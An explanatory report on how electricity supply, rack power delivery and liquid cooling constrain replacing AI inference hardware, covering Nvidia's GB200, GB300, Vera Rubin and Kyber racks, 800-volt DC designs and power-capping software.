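# How power, cooling and hardware failures limit the replacement of AI inference hardware

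## What an AI rack is and what it means to upgrade one

Data centres that serve AI models consist mostly of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, as distinct from training, which creates the model. For years, operators usually bought accelerators in servers of eight, put a few servers in a metal rack and cooled them with air. Since late 2024, large models have increasingly run on rack-scale systems instead. Nvidia's first, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 GPUs so closely that software treats the rack as one machine. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred average American homes, and needs liquid cooling.

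Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year and promises more output from the same electricity. It projects that its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, will produce up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, which is about two years older. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, interprets this sales pitch to mean that electricity, not silicon, is the scarce resource. On that reading, an operator with a full building and no prospect of a bigger grid connection should scrap its old racks as soon as the new ones arrive, which leaves open why anyone would keep them running.

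### Tokens, watts and joules

Serving a request takes two stages. In the first, prefill, the accelerators process the entire prompt at once, and their arithmetic speed usually limits how fast they finish. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token (often a whole word, sometimes part of one) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For each token, the accelerators must fetch the model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far (the KV cache) from memory, so memory speed usually limits this stage.

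The small print under one of Nvidia's GB200 performance claims illustrates the difference. The test prompt has 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a novella, and the first token of the answer has to appear within 5 seconds. Each later token takes 50 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,024 tokens needs another 51 seconds. The reader sees 20 tokens a second, a rate engineers call interactivity.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Dividing a machine's power by the number of tokens it produces per second gives its energy per token. A site that produces a million tokens per second from each megawatt therefore uses one joule per token.

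A rack drawing 227 kilowatts all year uses about 2,000 megawatt-hours. Lockwood (2026) estimates in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft pays around $100 per megawatt-hour, which would make the rack's yearly electricity bill about $200,000. That is small compared with the price of the rack, which is in the millions of dollars. But the grid connection, transformers and cooling plant limit how many megawatts a site can use at any moment, and paying a larger electricity bill does not raise that limit. At a power-limited site, which has no spare power capacity, the operator can run new hardware only by switching old hardware off.

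### Inside an NVL72

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes and benchmarks a GB300 NVL72 rack, the successor to the GB200 version. The rack has 18 compute trays, removable units that each hold four GPUs and two CPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Another nine trays hold only switches, with two switch chips in each. Every GPU has 18 ports for NVLink, Nvidia's fastest internal network, and connects to each of the 18 switch chips, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. Each GPU can move up to 1.8 terabytes per second over NVLink. The 72 GPUs form one NVLink domain.

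The DGX A100, an older 8-GPU server that Raffi and colleagues also tested, uses the same arrangement on a smaller scale. Six switch chips join its GPUs, and its internal network carries 4.8 terabytes per second in total, compared with the rack's 130. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth for traffic leaving the rack, an order of magnitude less than it has inside.

This matters for serving because the largest models are spread over many GPUs. Most of them are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. These may sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange results for every token. Arithmetic speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a rack's usefulness. The research group Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a November 2026 estimate that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that estimate, the world's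 capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Close wiring also determines how much hardware an operator must replace at once. The GB200 uses fifth-generation NVLink and Vera Rubin uses the sixth, and Nvidia sells each as a complete rack. A technician can replace a faulty compute tray with another of the same kind, but an operator who wants the new generation has to buy a whole rack. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the server maker 2CRSi, lists one exception, an 8-GPU Rubin server that draws about 24 kilowatts and lets a customer fill a rack gradually, though it also requires liquid cooling.

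### Nvidia's racks from Hopper to Kyber

| Generation | GPUs in one NVLink domain | First systems | Rated chip power | Rack power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 | 2022–2023 | 0.7 kW | about 40 kW with four servers | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | Late 2024 | about 1.2 kW | about 120–130 kW | Liquid, with fans for some parts |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 2025 | about 1.4 kW | up to about 140 kW | Liquid, with fans for some parts |
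| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | August–October 2026 | 2.3 kW (reported) | about 190–230 kW | Liquid throughout |
| Rubin Ultra in the Kyber rack | 144 | Planned for 2027, reportedly 2028 | Not published | 600 kW, announced for an earlier design | Liquid |

A chip's rated power, or TDP, is the sustained heat output that engineers plan for when they design its power supply and cooling. The chip may draw less in use.

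The range of 120 to 140 kilowatts for the two Blackwell racks (GB200 and GB300) appears in valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a Korean blog series, and is best read as approximate. The upper end of the Vera Rubin range, 230 kilowatts, is solid. Nvidia's documentation for its power-management software now uses 227 kilowatts per rack with the GPUs at their highest setting, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same number. The lower end, 190 kilowatts, belongs to a setting that caps the chips to get more work from each watt. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 guide*, from a company that rents out GPUs, traces both of these widely repeated figures to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, and adds that Nvidia publishes no rack figure, which is no longer true.

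The chip figure is less certain, because Nvidia has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that the rating rose from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts before launch. That is consistent with the rack's 227 kilowatts, since 72 chips at 2.3 kilowatts would draw about 166 and leave about 60 for CPUs, switches and everything else in the cabinet.

Even the rack figure understates how much site power a GPU needs. Supermicro plans 5 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks. The racks account for 3.6 megawatts, and the rest is for the systems around them. The full 5 megawatts comes to about 4.3 kilowatts per GPU, nearly twice the chip's reported rating. This larger figure is called all-in power, and it includes each accelerator's share of networking, storage, conversion losses and cooling.

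Launch dates also need some care, because a rack can be running long before any model trained on it is released. Lockwood dates the first GB200 NVL72 running at Microsoft to October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained even partly on such racks until December 2025 at the earliest. Vera Rubin seems to be rolling out faster. According to the company statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), the racks were shipping in the quarter to 25 October and were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that sales of the platform reached $20 billion in that first quarter.

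The Kyber row is uncertain. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced Kyber in March 2025 as a 600-kilowatt rack for the second half of 2027. In July 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported a delay to 2028 and attributed it to trouble making the large circuit board that replaces the rack's internal cables. Nvidia is also understood to have cut the Rubin Ultra chip from four pieces of silicon to two. Nvidia replied only that its roadmap is "intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called the roadmap "on track", again without giving a date for Kyber. The 600-kilowatt figure also looks out of date, because it described a rack with twice as much silicon in each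 chip package. Lockwood notes that Nvidia did not restate the power when it showed a revised Kyber in March 2026.

Nvidia's rack names are confusing because the company has changed how it counts GPUs. For a while it called the Vera Rubin rack "NVL144", counting the two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in each of the rack's 72 GPU packages. It went back to counting packages in January 2026, and an Nvidia blog post now has an editor's note about the change. Older articles about the "Vera Rubin NVL144" therefore describe the same 72-GPU rack that Nvidia sells today. "Kyber NVL144" is a different machine, with 144 packages.

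Some other companies divide the work among chips and racks differently. According to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) in *Vera Rubin*, Google's TPUs worked at rack scale before the GB200 did. A rack holds 64 of Google's 2025 Ironwood TPUs, and optical switches can connect up to 9,216 of them. AMD's Helios rack closely follows Nvidia's design, with 72 GPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 weaker Ascend chips over 16 racks, which makes each rack less dense but takes up far more floor space overall. Most of the public detail on power and replacement concerns Nvidia, although Google's chips also ship in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

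### Three different upgrades

People use "upgrade" for at least three things, and scarce power affects each of them differently.

One kind of upgrade is adding racks in a new building. No old hardware has to be removed, and the architects can plan the floors, pipes and transformers around the new racks. The Japanese company Noetra is working with Nvidia on such a site for 27,500 Rubin GPUs. That is about 382 racks, which at 227 kilowatts each would need about 87 megawatts before cooling. Delays in a project like this come from securing the power and finishing construction, regardless of how old anyone's existing chips are.

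Replacement in the strict sense means swapping racks in an old building, where the available power limits how many new racks can run. A hall with 100 Hopper racks at 40 kilowatts each uses 4 megawatts and holds 3,200 GPUs. The same 4 megawatts will run 17 Vera Rubin racks with 1,224 GPUs. If each new GPU does several times the work of an old one, the hall still does much more work overall. But 83 of the 100 rack positions are left empty, and each of the other 17 needs liquid cooling, which the hall lacks, and more than five times the power its wiring was built for.

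A GB200 hall is easier to upgrade. It already has liquid loops, and Lockwood notes that Vera Rubin uses the same rack design, known as Oberon. Even so, only 17 Vera Rubin racks can replace 30 GB200 racks that draw 130 kilowatts each, because each new rack draws about 75 per cent more power and gives off that much more heat. The extra power also offsets some of the new rack's gain in speed. Nvidia's tenfold figure is a projection for one model and one prompt length. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, an independent write-up, chuanli11 guesses that most software, without special tuning, will run 1.5 to 2 times faster than on a GB300 rack. If so, the gain per megawatt for untuned software could be close to zero.

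The third kind of upgrade is moving old chips to lighter work. New racks take the long conversations and the customers who pay for speed, while older servers run smaller models or jobs that can wait overnight. In its projections for Vera Rubin, Nvidia divides customers into price tiers, and the free tier runs a model with 235 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 235 gigabytes of memory. An 8-GPU H100 server has 640, so hardware from 2022 can still hold it comfortably. This is the cheapest of the three kinds of upgrade, and the operator doesn't have to write anything off. But the old servers still take up part of the site's power, which is a problem if the site has none to spare.

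Vera Rubin's $20 billion in quarterly sales is good evidence of demand, but not of replacement, because Nvidia reports a sale the same way whether the rack goes into a new hall or replaces a GB200.

### Three meanings of "how long it lasts"

Physical life is how long the hardware works, allowing for repairs. Accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase cost in its books, commonly five or six at the large cloud companies. Suppose a firm buys a rack for $3 million and writes it off evenly over six years. If it retires the rack after four years, it must book the remaining $1 million as a loss, minus whatever it gets for selling the rack. The loss looks bad in a quarterly report, but the firm has already spent the cash and keeping the rack would not bring it back.

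Economic life is how long running the hardware remains the best use of its place on the site. It ought to decide when hardware is replaced, but it is also the hardest lifetime to estimate. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time falls by 70 to 80 per cent in two years, or about half each year. A GPU can still be worth running after that. The same post discusses revenue of $30 billion or $150 billion a year from a gigawatt of GPUs, against an electricity bill of about $850 million. Even the lower figure, reduced by 80 per cent, leaves $6 billion, about seven times the cost of the electricity. An owner with power to spare would keep those GPUs on for years. At a power-limited site, the owner has to compare them with what a new rack could earn from the same megawatts, after paying for the rack and the building work. The same GPUs may then already be past their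 economic life, even if they work perfectly.

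## How a rack draws electricity

An AI processor runs on about 1 volt, while the power line into its building may carry 35,000 volts. The equipment in between lowers the voltage in stages, and every stage turns some of the electricity into heat. Cooling, networking and emergency reserves further reduce the share of the site's power available to the chips.

### From the grid to the chip

Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual route from the grid to the chip. A transformer lowers the grid's 35,000 volts of alternating current (AC) to 415 or 480 volts. The power then goes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load in an outage until backup generators start. Inside the rack, power shelves convert the AC to direct current (DC) at about 50 volts (labeled 48, 50 or 54 volts, depending on the design). A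 busbar, a thick copper conductor running the height of the rack, carries the current to the trays. There, one converter lowers the voltage to 12 volts, and regulators next to the chip lower it to about 1 volt.

The losses below are engineering rules of thumb, not measurements of an NVL72.

| Stage | Output | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Site transformer | 415–480 V AC | about 1% |
| UPS | 415–480 V AC | 3–5% |
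| Rack power shelf | about 50 V DC | 2.5–4% |
| Converter on the tray | 12 V DC | 2–3% |
| Regulators beside the chip | about 1 V DC | about 10% |

Multiplying the efficiencies of the power-conversion stages implies that roughly 81 of every 100 watts reach the chips. Nvidia says only that end-to-end efficiency can be below 90 per cent.

These percentages assume a steady load. A converter uses some power just to keep switching, which is a larger share of the total at light load, and its resistive losses rise at heavy load, so it is most efficient at moderate load. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) points out that a chain of efficient converters can still perform worse than its ratings suggest, because AI racks seldom hold one load for long.

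The power shelves also limit how much power a rack can draw. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia's reference design for Vera Rubin has four 110-kilowatt shelves. Any three can supply 330 kilowatts, so the rack keeps running if one fails. According to *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, the equivalent equipment for the previous generation can supply at most 145 kilowatts and uses 60-ampere supply cables, while Vera Rubin uses 100-ampere cables. So although a GB200 hall already has the right kind of cooling, its electrical connections are too small for a 227-kilowatt rack.

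### What a GPU needs beyond its rated power

The GB200's GPU is rated at 1.2 kilowatts, but SemiAnalysis's page on the NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 lists its all-in power as about 1.87 kilowatts. The other 0.67 kilowatts goes to the GPU's share of the CPUs, network cards and cooling.

Other published figures allow a rough breakdown. Chu and colleagues give about 3 kilowatts for the circuit board that holds two GPUs and a CPU, or 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the CPU and the rest of the board add about 0.3 kilowatts to each GPU's own draw. A complete rack draws 120 to 130 kilowatts, or 1.7 to 1.8 per GPU, which leaves 0.2 or 0.3 for switches, fans, conversion losses and everything else in the cabinet. The remaining 0.1 or 0.2 would then be used outside the rack, mostly in the cooling plant.

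Supermicro's figure of 4.3 kilowatts per Vera Rubin GPU is the power reserved so that every rack can draw its maximum. Comparing it with the 1.87-kilowatt figure would exaggerate how much more electricity the new chip needs.

Nvidia has published a similar breakdown for a whole site. Of 100 megawatts from the grid, 20 go to facility overhead and 10 to electrical losses in the racks. Another 10 reach the racks but produce nothing useful because of failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving a job's progress so that it can resume after a fault), which leaves 60 for AI work. Checkpointing is mainly used in training, so a site that only serves models should lose less than 10 megawatts this way.

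### Why denser racks need a higher voltage

Current is power divided by voltage. At 50 volts, a 120-kilowatt rack needs 2,400 amperes and a 600-kilowatt rack needs 12,000. The heat a conductor gives off equals its resistance times the square of the current, so five times the current produces 25 times the heat in the same piece of copper.

A busbar two metres long could plausibly have a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm. It would give off about 115 watts of heat at 2,400 amperes and nearly 2,900 watts at 12,000 amperes. That is still only half a per cent of the rack's power, but all of it is released in one strip of metal and its connectors, and the obvious remedy is a much thicker strip. Nvidia estimates that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar. Its power shelves would take up 64 rack units, a stack almost three metres tall and taller than the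 rack itself.

At 800 volts, the 600-kilowatt rack needs only 750 amperes, and the same busbar would give off about 11 watts.

Nvidia has already raised the voltage inside the tray for the same reason. The Vera Rubin board that carries two GPUs and a CPU takes about 4,800 watts. At 12 volts, which Nvidia used for the previous board, it would need 400 amperes. Nvidia now supplies it at 50 volts and 96 amperes, and Chu and colleagues calculate that this cuts the loss on the way to the board by a factor of 17. The board itself converts the power to 12 volts, so the large currents travel only a short distance.

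Nvidia has been less consistent about when 50 volts stops being practical. In 2025 it wrote that the approach begins to reach physical limits above 200 kilowatts per rack. Vera Rubin is above that and still has a 50-volt busbar, although Nvidia had to raise the bar's rating from 2,900 to more than 5,000 amperes and cool it with liquid. Huntington and Tu now describe a further 54-volt generation, with liquid-cooled power shelves, that can supply up to 570 kilowatts, which would mean more than 10,000 amperes. Higher density does push designers towards a higher voltage, but evidently there is no fixed number of kilowatts at which they switch.

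### The 800-volt design and how far it has got

In the full version of the new design, equipment at the edge of the building converts the grid's AC to 800-volt DC once, and cables carry that to the racks. Batteries can connect directly to the DC side, so the design doesn't need a conventional UPS, which converts AC to DC and back. In the rack, a single converter beside the GPU divides the voltage by 64, to 12.5 volts. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) describes early versions that still convert to 48 volts first, and a longer-term aim of lowering the final voltage to 6.25 volts.

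*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, 2026) names three technologies that this requires: converters with very large step-down ratios, DC wiring throughout the building, and solid-state transformers. Solid-state transformers use fast electronic switches to do the work of a conventional transformer, and can in principle convert the grid's medium voltage to 800 volts DC in one unit. Most of those on sale accept around 15,000 volts, according to Huntington and Tu, whereas many large AI sites take power at 34,500 volts. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of these transformers towards 2029.

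Nvidia originally claimed that 800 volts would improve end-to-end efficiency by up to 5 per cent and use 45 per cent less copper. There is little independent evidence for the energy saving. *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center* (2026) found lower energy consumption than with a conventional UPS chain, but it applied real data-centre load profiles to a simulated power system. Even the full 5 per cent would be small compared with the gains Nvidia advertises for each new chip. The stronger argument for 800 volts is that megawatt racks would be very hard to build without it.

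Direct current also brings a safety problem. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps to put out an electric arc, but direct current never does, so an arc from a loose connector can keep burning. In Nvidia's design, which borrows from electric-car chargers, the connector locks into the rack before the cable goes live, and the power cuts off before the lock releases. Breakers, grounding methods and certification for the building's DC wiring are still under development.

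Operators can adopt the design in parts. For halls with AC wiring, Nvidia offers a power rack, a separate cabinet that stands beside the computing racks and supplies them with 800 volts. A Vera Rubin rack fed this way still has to step the voltage down to 54 volts for its busbar, so the operator gets little of the promised simplification. The cabinet does provide room for backup batteries and extra power supplies that no longer fit in the computing rack, but it takes up floor space and needs 12 to 24 AC supply cables of its own. Huntington and Tu expect a larger unit, which can supply a whole row with up to 2 megawatts, in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

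Deployment is at an early stage. Huntington and Tu call AC the default and say that 800 volts should coexist with it. They date the start of power-rack production to the third quarter of 2026. TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce describes the rack as optional for Vera Rubin customers. Chen's *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (2026) gives a later production date and cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that large-scale use of racks with a native 800-volt supply could slip beyond 2028. Kyber, the first rack that Nvidia planned around such a supply, is reportedly delayed to 2028. Foxconn has been building a 40-megawatt site in Taiwan for 800 volts, and Nvidia lists CoreWeave, Oracle and several other operators as designing for it.

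Voltage is therefore not much of an obstacle to the replacements that operators are considering now. Vera Rubin runs on ordinary 415- or 480-volt AC, provided the hall can supply enough power to each rack. An owner who expects to install Kyber later has a harder decision, because new AC wiring might need a power rack beside it within a few years.

### Why thousands of chips change load together

During training, thousands of GPUs perform the same calculation on different data. They all compute at full power, then wait while they exchange results, then start again. A rack can go from about 30 per cent of its maximum power to 100 per cent and back within milliseconds, and because the racks do this simultaneously, the swings add up across the building. Nvidia describes changes of hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Power stations may take from one to 90 minutes to adjust their output, and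 regular swings can set off oscillations in the grid.

Inference should be much gentler on the grid. The GPUs serving one copy of a model still work in step, so a single rack's power can fluctuate sharply, but separate copies answer separate requests, so some are in prefill while others are decoding. Suppose 100 racks each fluctuate by 30 kilowatts. If they all moved in lockstep, the site's power would fluctuate by 3,000 kilowatts. If the racks are independent, the swings mostly cancel and the typical fluctuation is about 300 kilowatts, because the total grows only with the square root of the number of racks. User demand rises and falls for all racks at once, but usually over hours, which is slow enough for power stations to follow.

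Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains how newer racks smooth the swings in power draw. When a job starts, the controller raises the GPUs' power limit gradually. When a job stops suddenly, the GPUs can deliberately keep using electricity so that the rack's demand on the grid falls gradually. For the rapid changes in between, the power supplies contain capacitors, which charge when the GPUs draw little and discharge when they draw a lot. In Nvidia's test on a GB200 rack with the new power supplies, the peak draw from the grid while training a language model fell by 30 per cent.

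The capacitors store 65 joules per GPU, enough to run a 1.4-kilowatt chip for about 46 milliseconds. Nvidia advertises 20 times more storage for Vera Rubin but doesn't give the baseline. In the Vera Rubin power rack, each 18.3-kilowatt power supply stores 1,200 joules, enough for 66 milliseconds at full output. This is too little to help in a blackout, which requires batteries. The power rack has an optional set that supplies 80 kilowatts for a minute.

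Flattening power swings matters more for training than for inference. Racks training in lockstep raise and lower their power draw together, so a site must reserve power for the peaks. Flattening those peaks frees some of that reserve for more racks. When hundreds of racks serve unrelated requests, much of the variation already averages out.

### Reserved power and power caps

Provisioned power is the power a site reserves for a rack, normally the most the rack could ever draw. Actual consumption is lower much of the time. In one Nvidia example, racks with a combined reservation of 540 kilowatts leave 170 kilowatts unused, but the operator can't install more equipment because all the power is already reserved.

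One option is to lower the maximum power of each GPU. Vera Rubin has two standard settings. Max-P allows each GPU 2,300 watts, and Max-Q allows 1,800. According to Chu and colleagues, these are software settings on the same hardware, not two versions of the chip as early rumours suggested, and an operator can choose any other limit up to 2,300 watts. The rack uses about 20 per cent more power in Max-P than in Max-Q, but its performance increases by much less.

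A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and its power rises with the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power rises with the cube of the speed. Under that idealised rule, a GPU held to 1,800 watts instead of 2,300 uses 78 per cent of the power and runs at 92 per cent of the speed. Decode may slow down even less, because memory usually limits its speed, not arithmetic.

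Four megawatts can run 17 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts each, or 21 at 190 kilowatts. The 21 racks would do about as much work as 19 at full speed. The operator gets some 14 per cent more output from the same power, but has to buy four more racks. That may be a good deal at a site limited by power, but anywhere else it would make more sense to run fewer racks faster.

A fixed cap reserves the same power for an idle rack as for a busy one. Nvidia's DSX MaxLPS (for "Maximum Land Power Shell") is designed to share power among racks as they need it. Its software measures how much power each GPU and rack draws, finds unused allocations and raises the limits of racks that could use them, while keeping the group's total under a fixed budget. The operator can then install more racks than the site could run at full power at once.

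Nvidia reports that this reduced the power it had to provision for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts, enough to fit 39 per cent more racks. For Vera Rubin, the power fell from 136 to 101 kilowatts, enough for 35 per cent more racks. It says throughput held up in both cases. The test used one model on each machine, Kimi-K2.5 on the GB200 and DeepSeek-R1 on Vera Rubin. The Vera Rubin result is hard to interpret because the initial 136 kilowatts is far below the rack's rating of 227 kilowatts, and Nvidia doesn't explain the difference.

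Nvidia says DSX MaxLPS, its approach to managing a site's power, can support up to 40 per cent more GPUs. In its example, a site whose total energy use is 1.1 times that of its computing equipment supports 400 Vera Rubin GPUs per megawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* reports the same ratio for a larger site, with 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts. Leaving networking aside, a megawatt at such a site would otherwise support 288 GPUs in racks set to Max-P, so 400 is about 40 per cent more. It would support 344 in racks set to Max-Q, which draw 190 kilowatts each, so an operator who already uses that setting would gain only about 16 per cent. Chu and colleagues say that several large operators and AI labs already cap their GPUs' power.

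The drawback is that GPUs slow down when many racks are busy at once. Suppose a site with 500 kilowatts for GB200 racks installs five of them instead of four, and each needs 125 kilowatts at the same time. The software has to limit each to 100. If the GPUs absorb the entire cut, their combined power falls from about 86 kilowatts per rack to 61, and by the cube rule they run about 11 per cent slower. The five slower racks still do more work than four fast ones, but users wait longer for answers at the busiest time of day. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for operators who want to try the method, therefore has them check throughput and latency as well as whether the racks stayed within their power budget.

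Training leaves less power to reclaim, because the racks reach peak power at the same time. Software's savings on construction are also limited to the shared supply upstream of the racks. Nvidia tells operators to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for Max-P, since any rack may get the extra power.

For replacement, the list of supported hardware may matter as much as the percentages. MaxLPS works with Blackwell systems, including the GB200 and GB300, and with Vera Rubin. A GB200 owner with empty rack positions and enough cooling could therefore add racks of the same generation within the existing power budget, without removing anything. Hopper isn't on the list, so operators can't use MaxLPS to move unused power between Hopper servers, though they can still cap those servers' power by hand.

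## How the heat is removed

Almost all the power a rack draws turns into heat. A 120-kilowatt rack 60 centimetres wide gives off as much heat as 60 household fan heaters.

### Why air cooling gives out

Air and water both remove heat by warming up as they flow past something hot. The amount follows from one equation:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, about 1,005 joules for air and 4,186 for water.

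Cooling a 120-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about 8 kilograms of air per second (120,000 watts divided by 15 degrees and by air's specific heat, 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree). A cubic metre of air weighs roughly 1.2 kilograms, so the rack needs 6.6 cubic metres every second. Water that warms by only 10 degrees removes the same heat at 2.9 litres per second, which a pipe 5 centimetres across can easily carry.

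The front of the rack measures about 1.3 square metres, so the air would have to move at 5 metres per second even if the whole front were open. Trays and connectors block most of the front, and if a third of it is open, the speed rises to about 15 metres per second. This agrees with Nvidia's statement that air cooling at this density would need near-gale winds or air chilled to below freezing.

Fan power is an even bigger problem. The pressure needed to push air through the same gaps rises with the square of the flow, so fan power rises with the cube. Going from 40 to 120 kilowatts triples the airflow and multiplies fan power by about 27. SemiAnalysis says air-cooled H100 racks are usually limited to about 40 kilowatts, and that the GB200 needs liquid cooling mainly because it goes well past that level. Cooling a 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack with air would take 12.5 cubic metres of air per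 second.

### From the cold plate to the outdoors

The coolant first absorbs heat in a cold plate, a metal block with fine internal channels that sits on the chip. Pipes called manifolds run up the rack and feed the trays in parallel, through couplings that seal when a technician pulls a tray out. The coolant is usually three parts water to one part propylene glycol, and operators have to keep it close to that ratio. According to StorageReview's summary of a bulletin from the engineering society ASHRAE, a change in composition alters the coolant's viscosity and heat capacity, shifts the pumps away from their intended operating point and makes the heat exchangers less effective.

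The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the coolant's heat to a separate loop of building water without mixing the two liquids. The building water has to be a little colder than the coolant, and engineers call this difference the approach temperature. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) assumes 2 degrees, while one commercial unit that Nvidia lists can transfer 2 megawatts at 5 degrees.

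Supermicro offers a 250-kilowatt CDU that fits in the GB200 rack and a 1.3-megawatt one that stands in the row. The larger unit can cool about ten GB200 racks but only five Vera Rubin racks. For sites without building water, Supermicro also sells units that blow the heat into the room, where the air conditioning has to remove all of it.

Outdoors, operators have three main ways to get rid of the heat.

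| Equipment | How it works | Electricity | Water | Coldest water it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller | A compressor pumps heat from cold water to warmer surroundings | High | None, or high if paired with a tower | Well below the outdoor temperature |
| Evaporative tower | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | Low | High | Slightly above the temperature of a wet surface in the outdoor air |
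| Dry cooler | Fans blow outdoor air over finned pipes, as in a car radiator | Low | None | A few degrees above the outdoor temperature |

Ko and colleagues simulated a 2.1-megawatt hall in Tampa, Florida, with either a chiller and tower or a dry cooler. During a summer week at 75 to 100 per cent load, the chiller and tower drew 260 to 386 kilowatts, while the dry cooler's fans drew 9 to 17 kilowatts. Scaled to a 4-megawatt hall, the difference at the peak is about 0.7 megawatts, enough to power three Vera Rubin racks. The comparison favours the dry cooler because the simulated chiller made water at 12°C, colder than AI racks generally need.

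### What still needed air in Blackwell racks

Liquid removes most of the heat from Blackwell racks, and fans remove the rest. According to Lenovo, liquid removes 118 kilowatts from its GB300 NVL72 and air removes 18. The rack's switch trays are entirely liquid-cooled, and its compute trays are about 90 per cent liquid-cooled. In another document, Lenovo gives a slightly smaller air share, 10 per cent, and warns that a rack rated at 135 kilowatts can peak at 155.

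The remaining heat comes from parts without cold plates. *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling* (Manish AI) lists optical modules, storage drives and power boards. Each gives off little heat, and fitting a cold plate to every one costs money. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) describes leaving such parts without cold plates as an economic choice, and says that cold plates typically cover the parts that produce 70 to 80 per cent of a server's heat.

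Eighteen kilowatts is still more than a rack of ordinary servers gives off, and removing it takes a cubic metre of air per second and a supply of cold water on site. In the warm-water version of the Tampa hall, a fifth of the heat goes into the room, and the air conditioning supplies air at 18°C. The building's 45°C water is too warm to cool the air to that temperature, so Ko and colleagues had to add a separate small chiller.

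Vera Rubin racks have no fans. Nvidia says it redesigned the cooling for the parts that previously relied on air, and ran the liquid to several hot chips on each board through a single inlet and outlet. The air around these racks can therefore be warm, but storage and ordinary servers nearby may still need cold air.

Buyers whose data halls couldn't cool a full GB200 rack could get the same 72 GPUs spread over two racks. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia offers no two-rack version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, so the lower-density choice is the 8-GPU server.

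### How 45°C water can cool a chip

Coolant can enter a Vera Rubin rack at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog. At that 10-degree rise, a 227-kilowatt rack needs about 5.4 litres of coolant per second.

This works because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, and the chip is much hotter than 45°C. Its temperature is roughly

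chip temperature = temperature of the incoming coolant + chip power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than the coolant a chip must be for each watt of heat transferred. Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* reports that chips of this class can easily reach 95°C. If 95°C is the limit and the coolant arrives at 45°C, the chip can be at most 50°C hotter than the coolant, so a 2,300-watt chip needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.022°C per watt.

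*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, a 2017 experiment on a rack of liquid-cooled servers, measured a processor at 61°C with 45°C coolant while it drew about 140 watts, a thermal resistance of 0.115 degrees per watt. The same resistance would put a Rubin chip 265 degrees above its coolant. But Rubin has a far larger surface through which heat can leave, and Nvidia has also improved the path to the cold plate. Chu and colleagues describe a two-part metal lid that spreads the heat, with liquid metal between the lid and the cold plate and a layer of gold to prevent corrosion.

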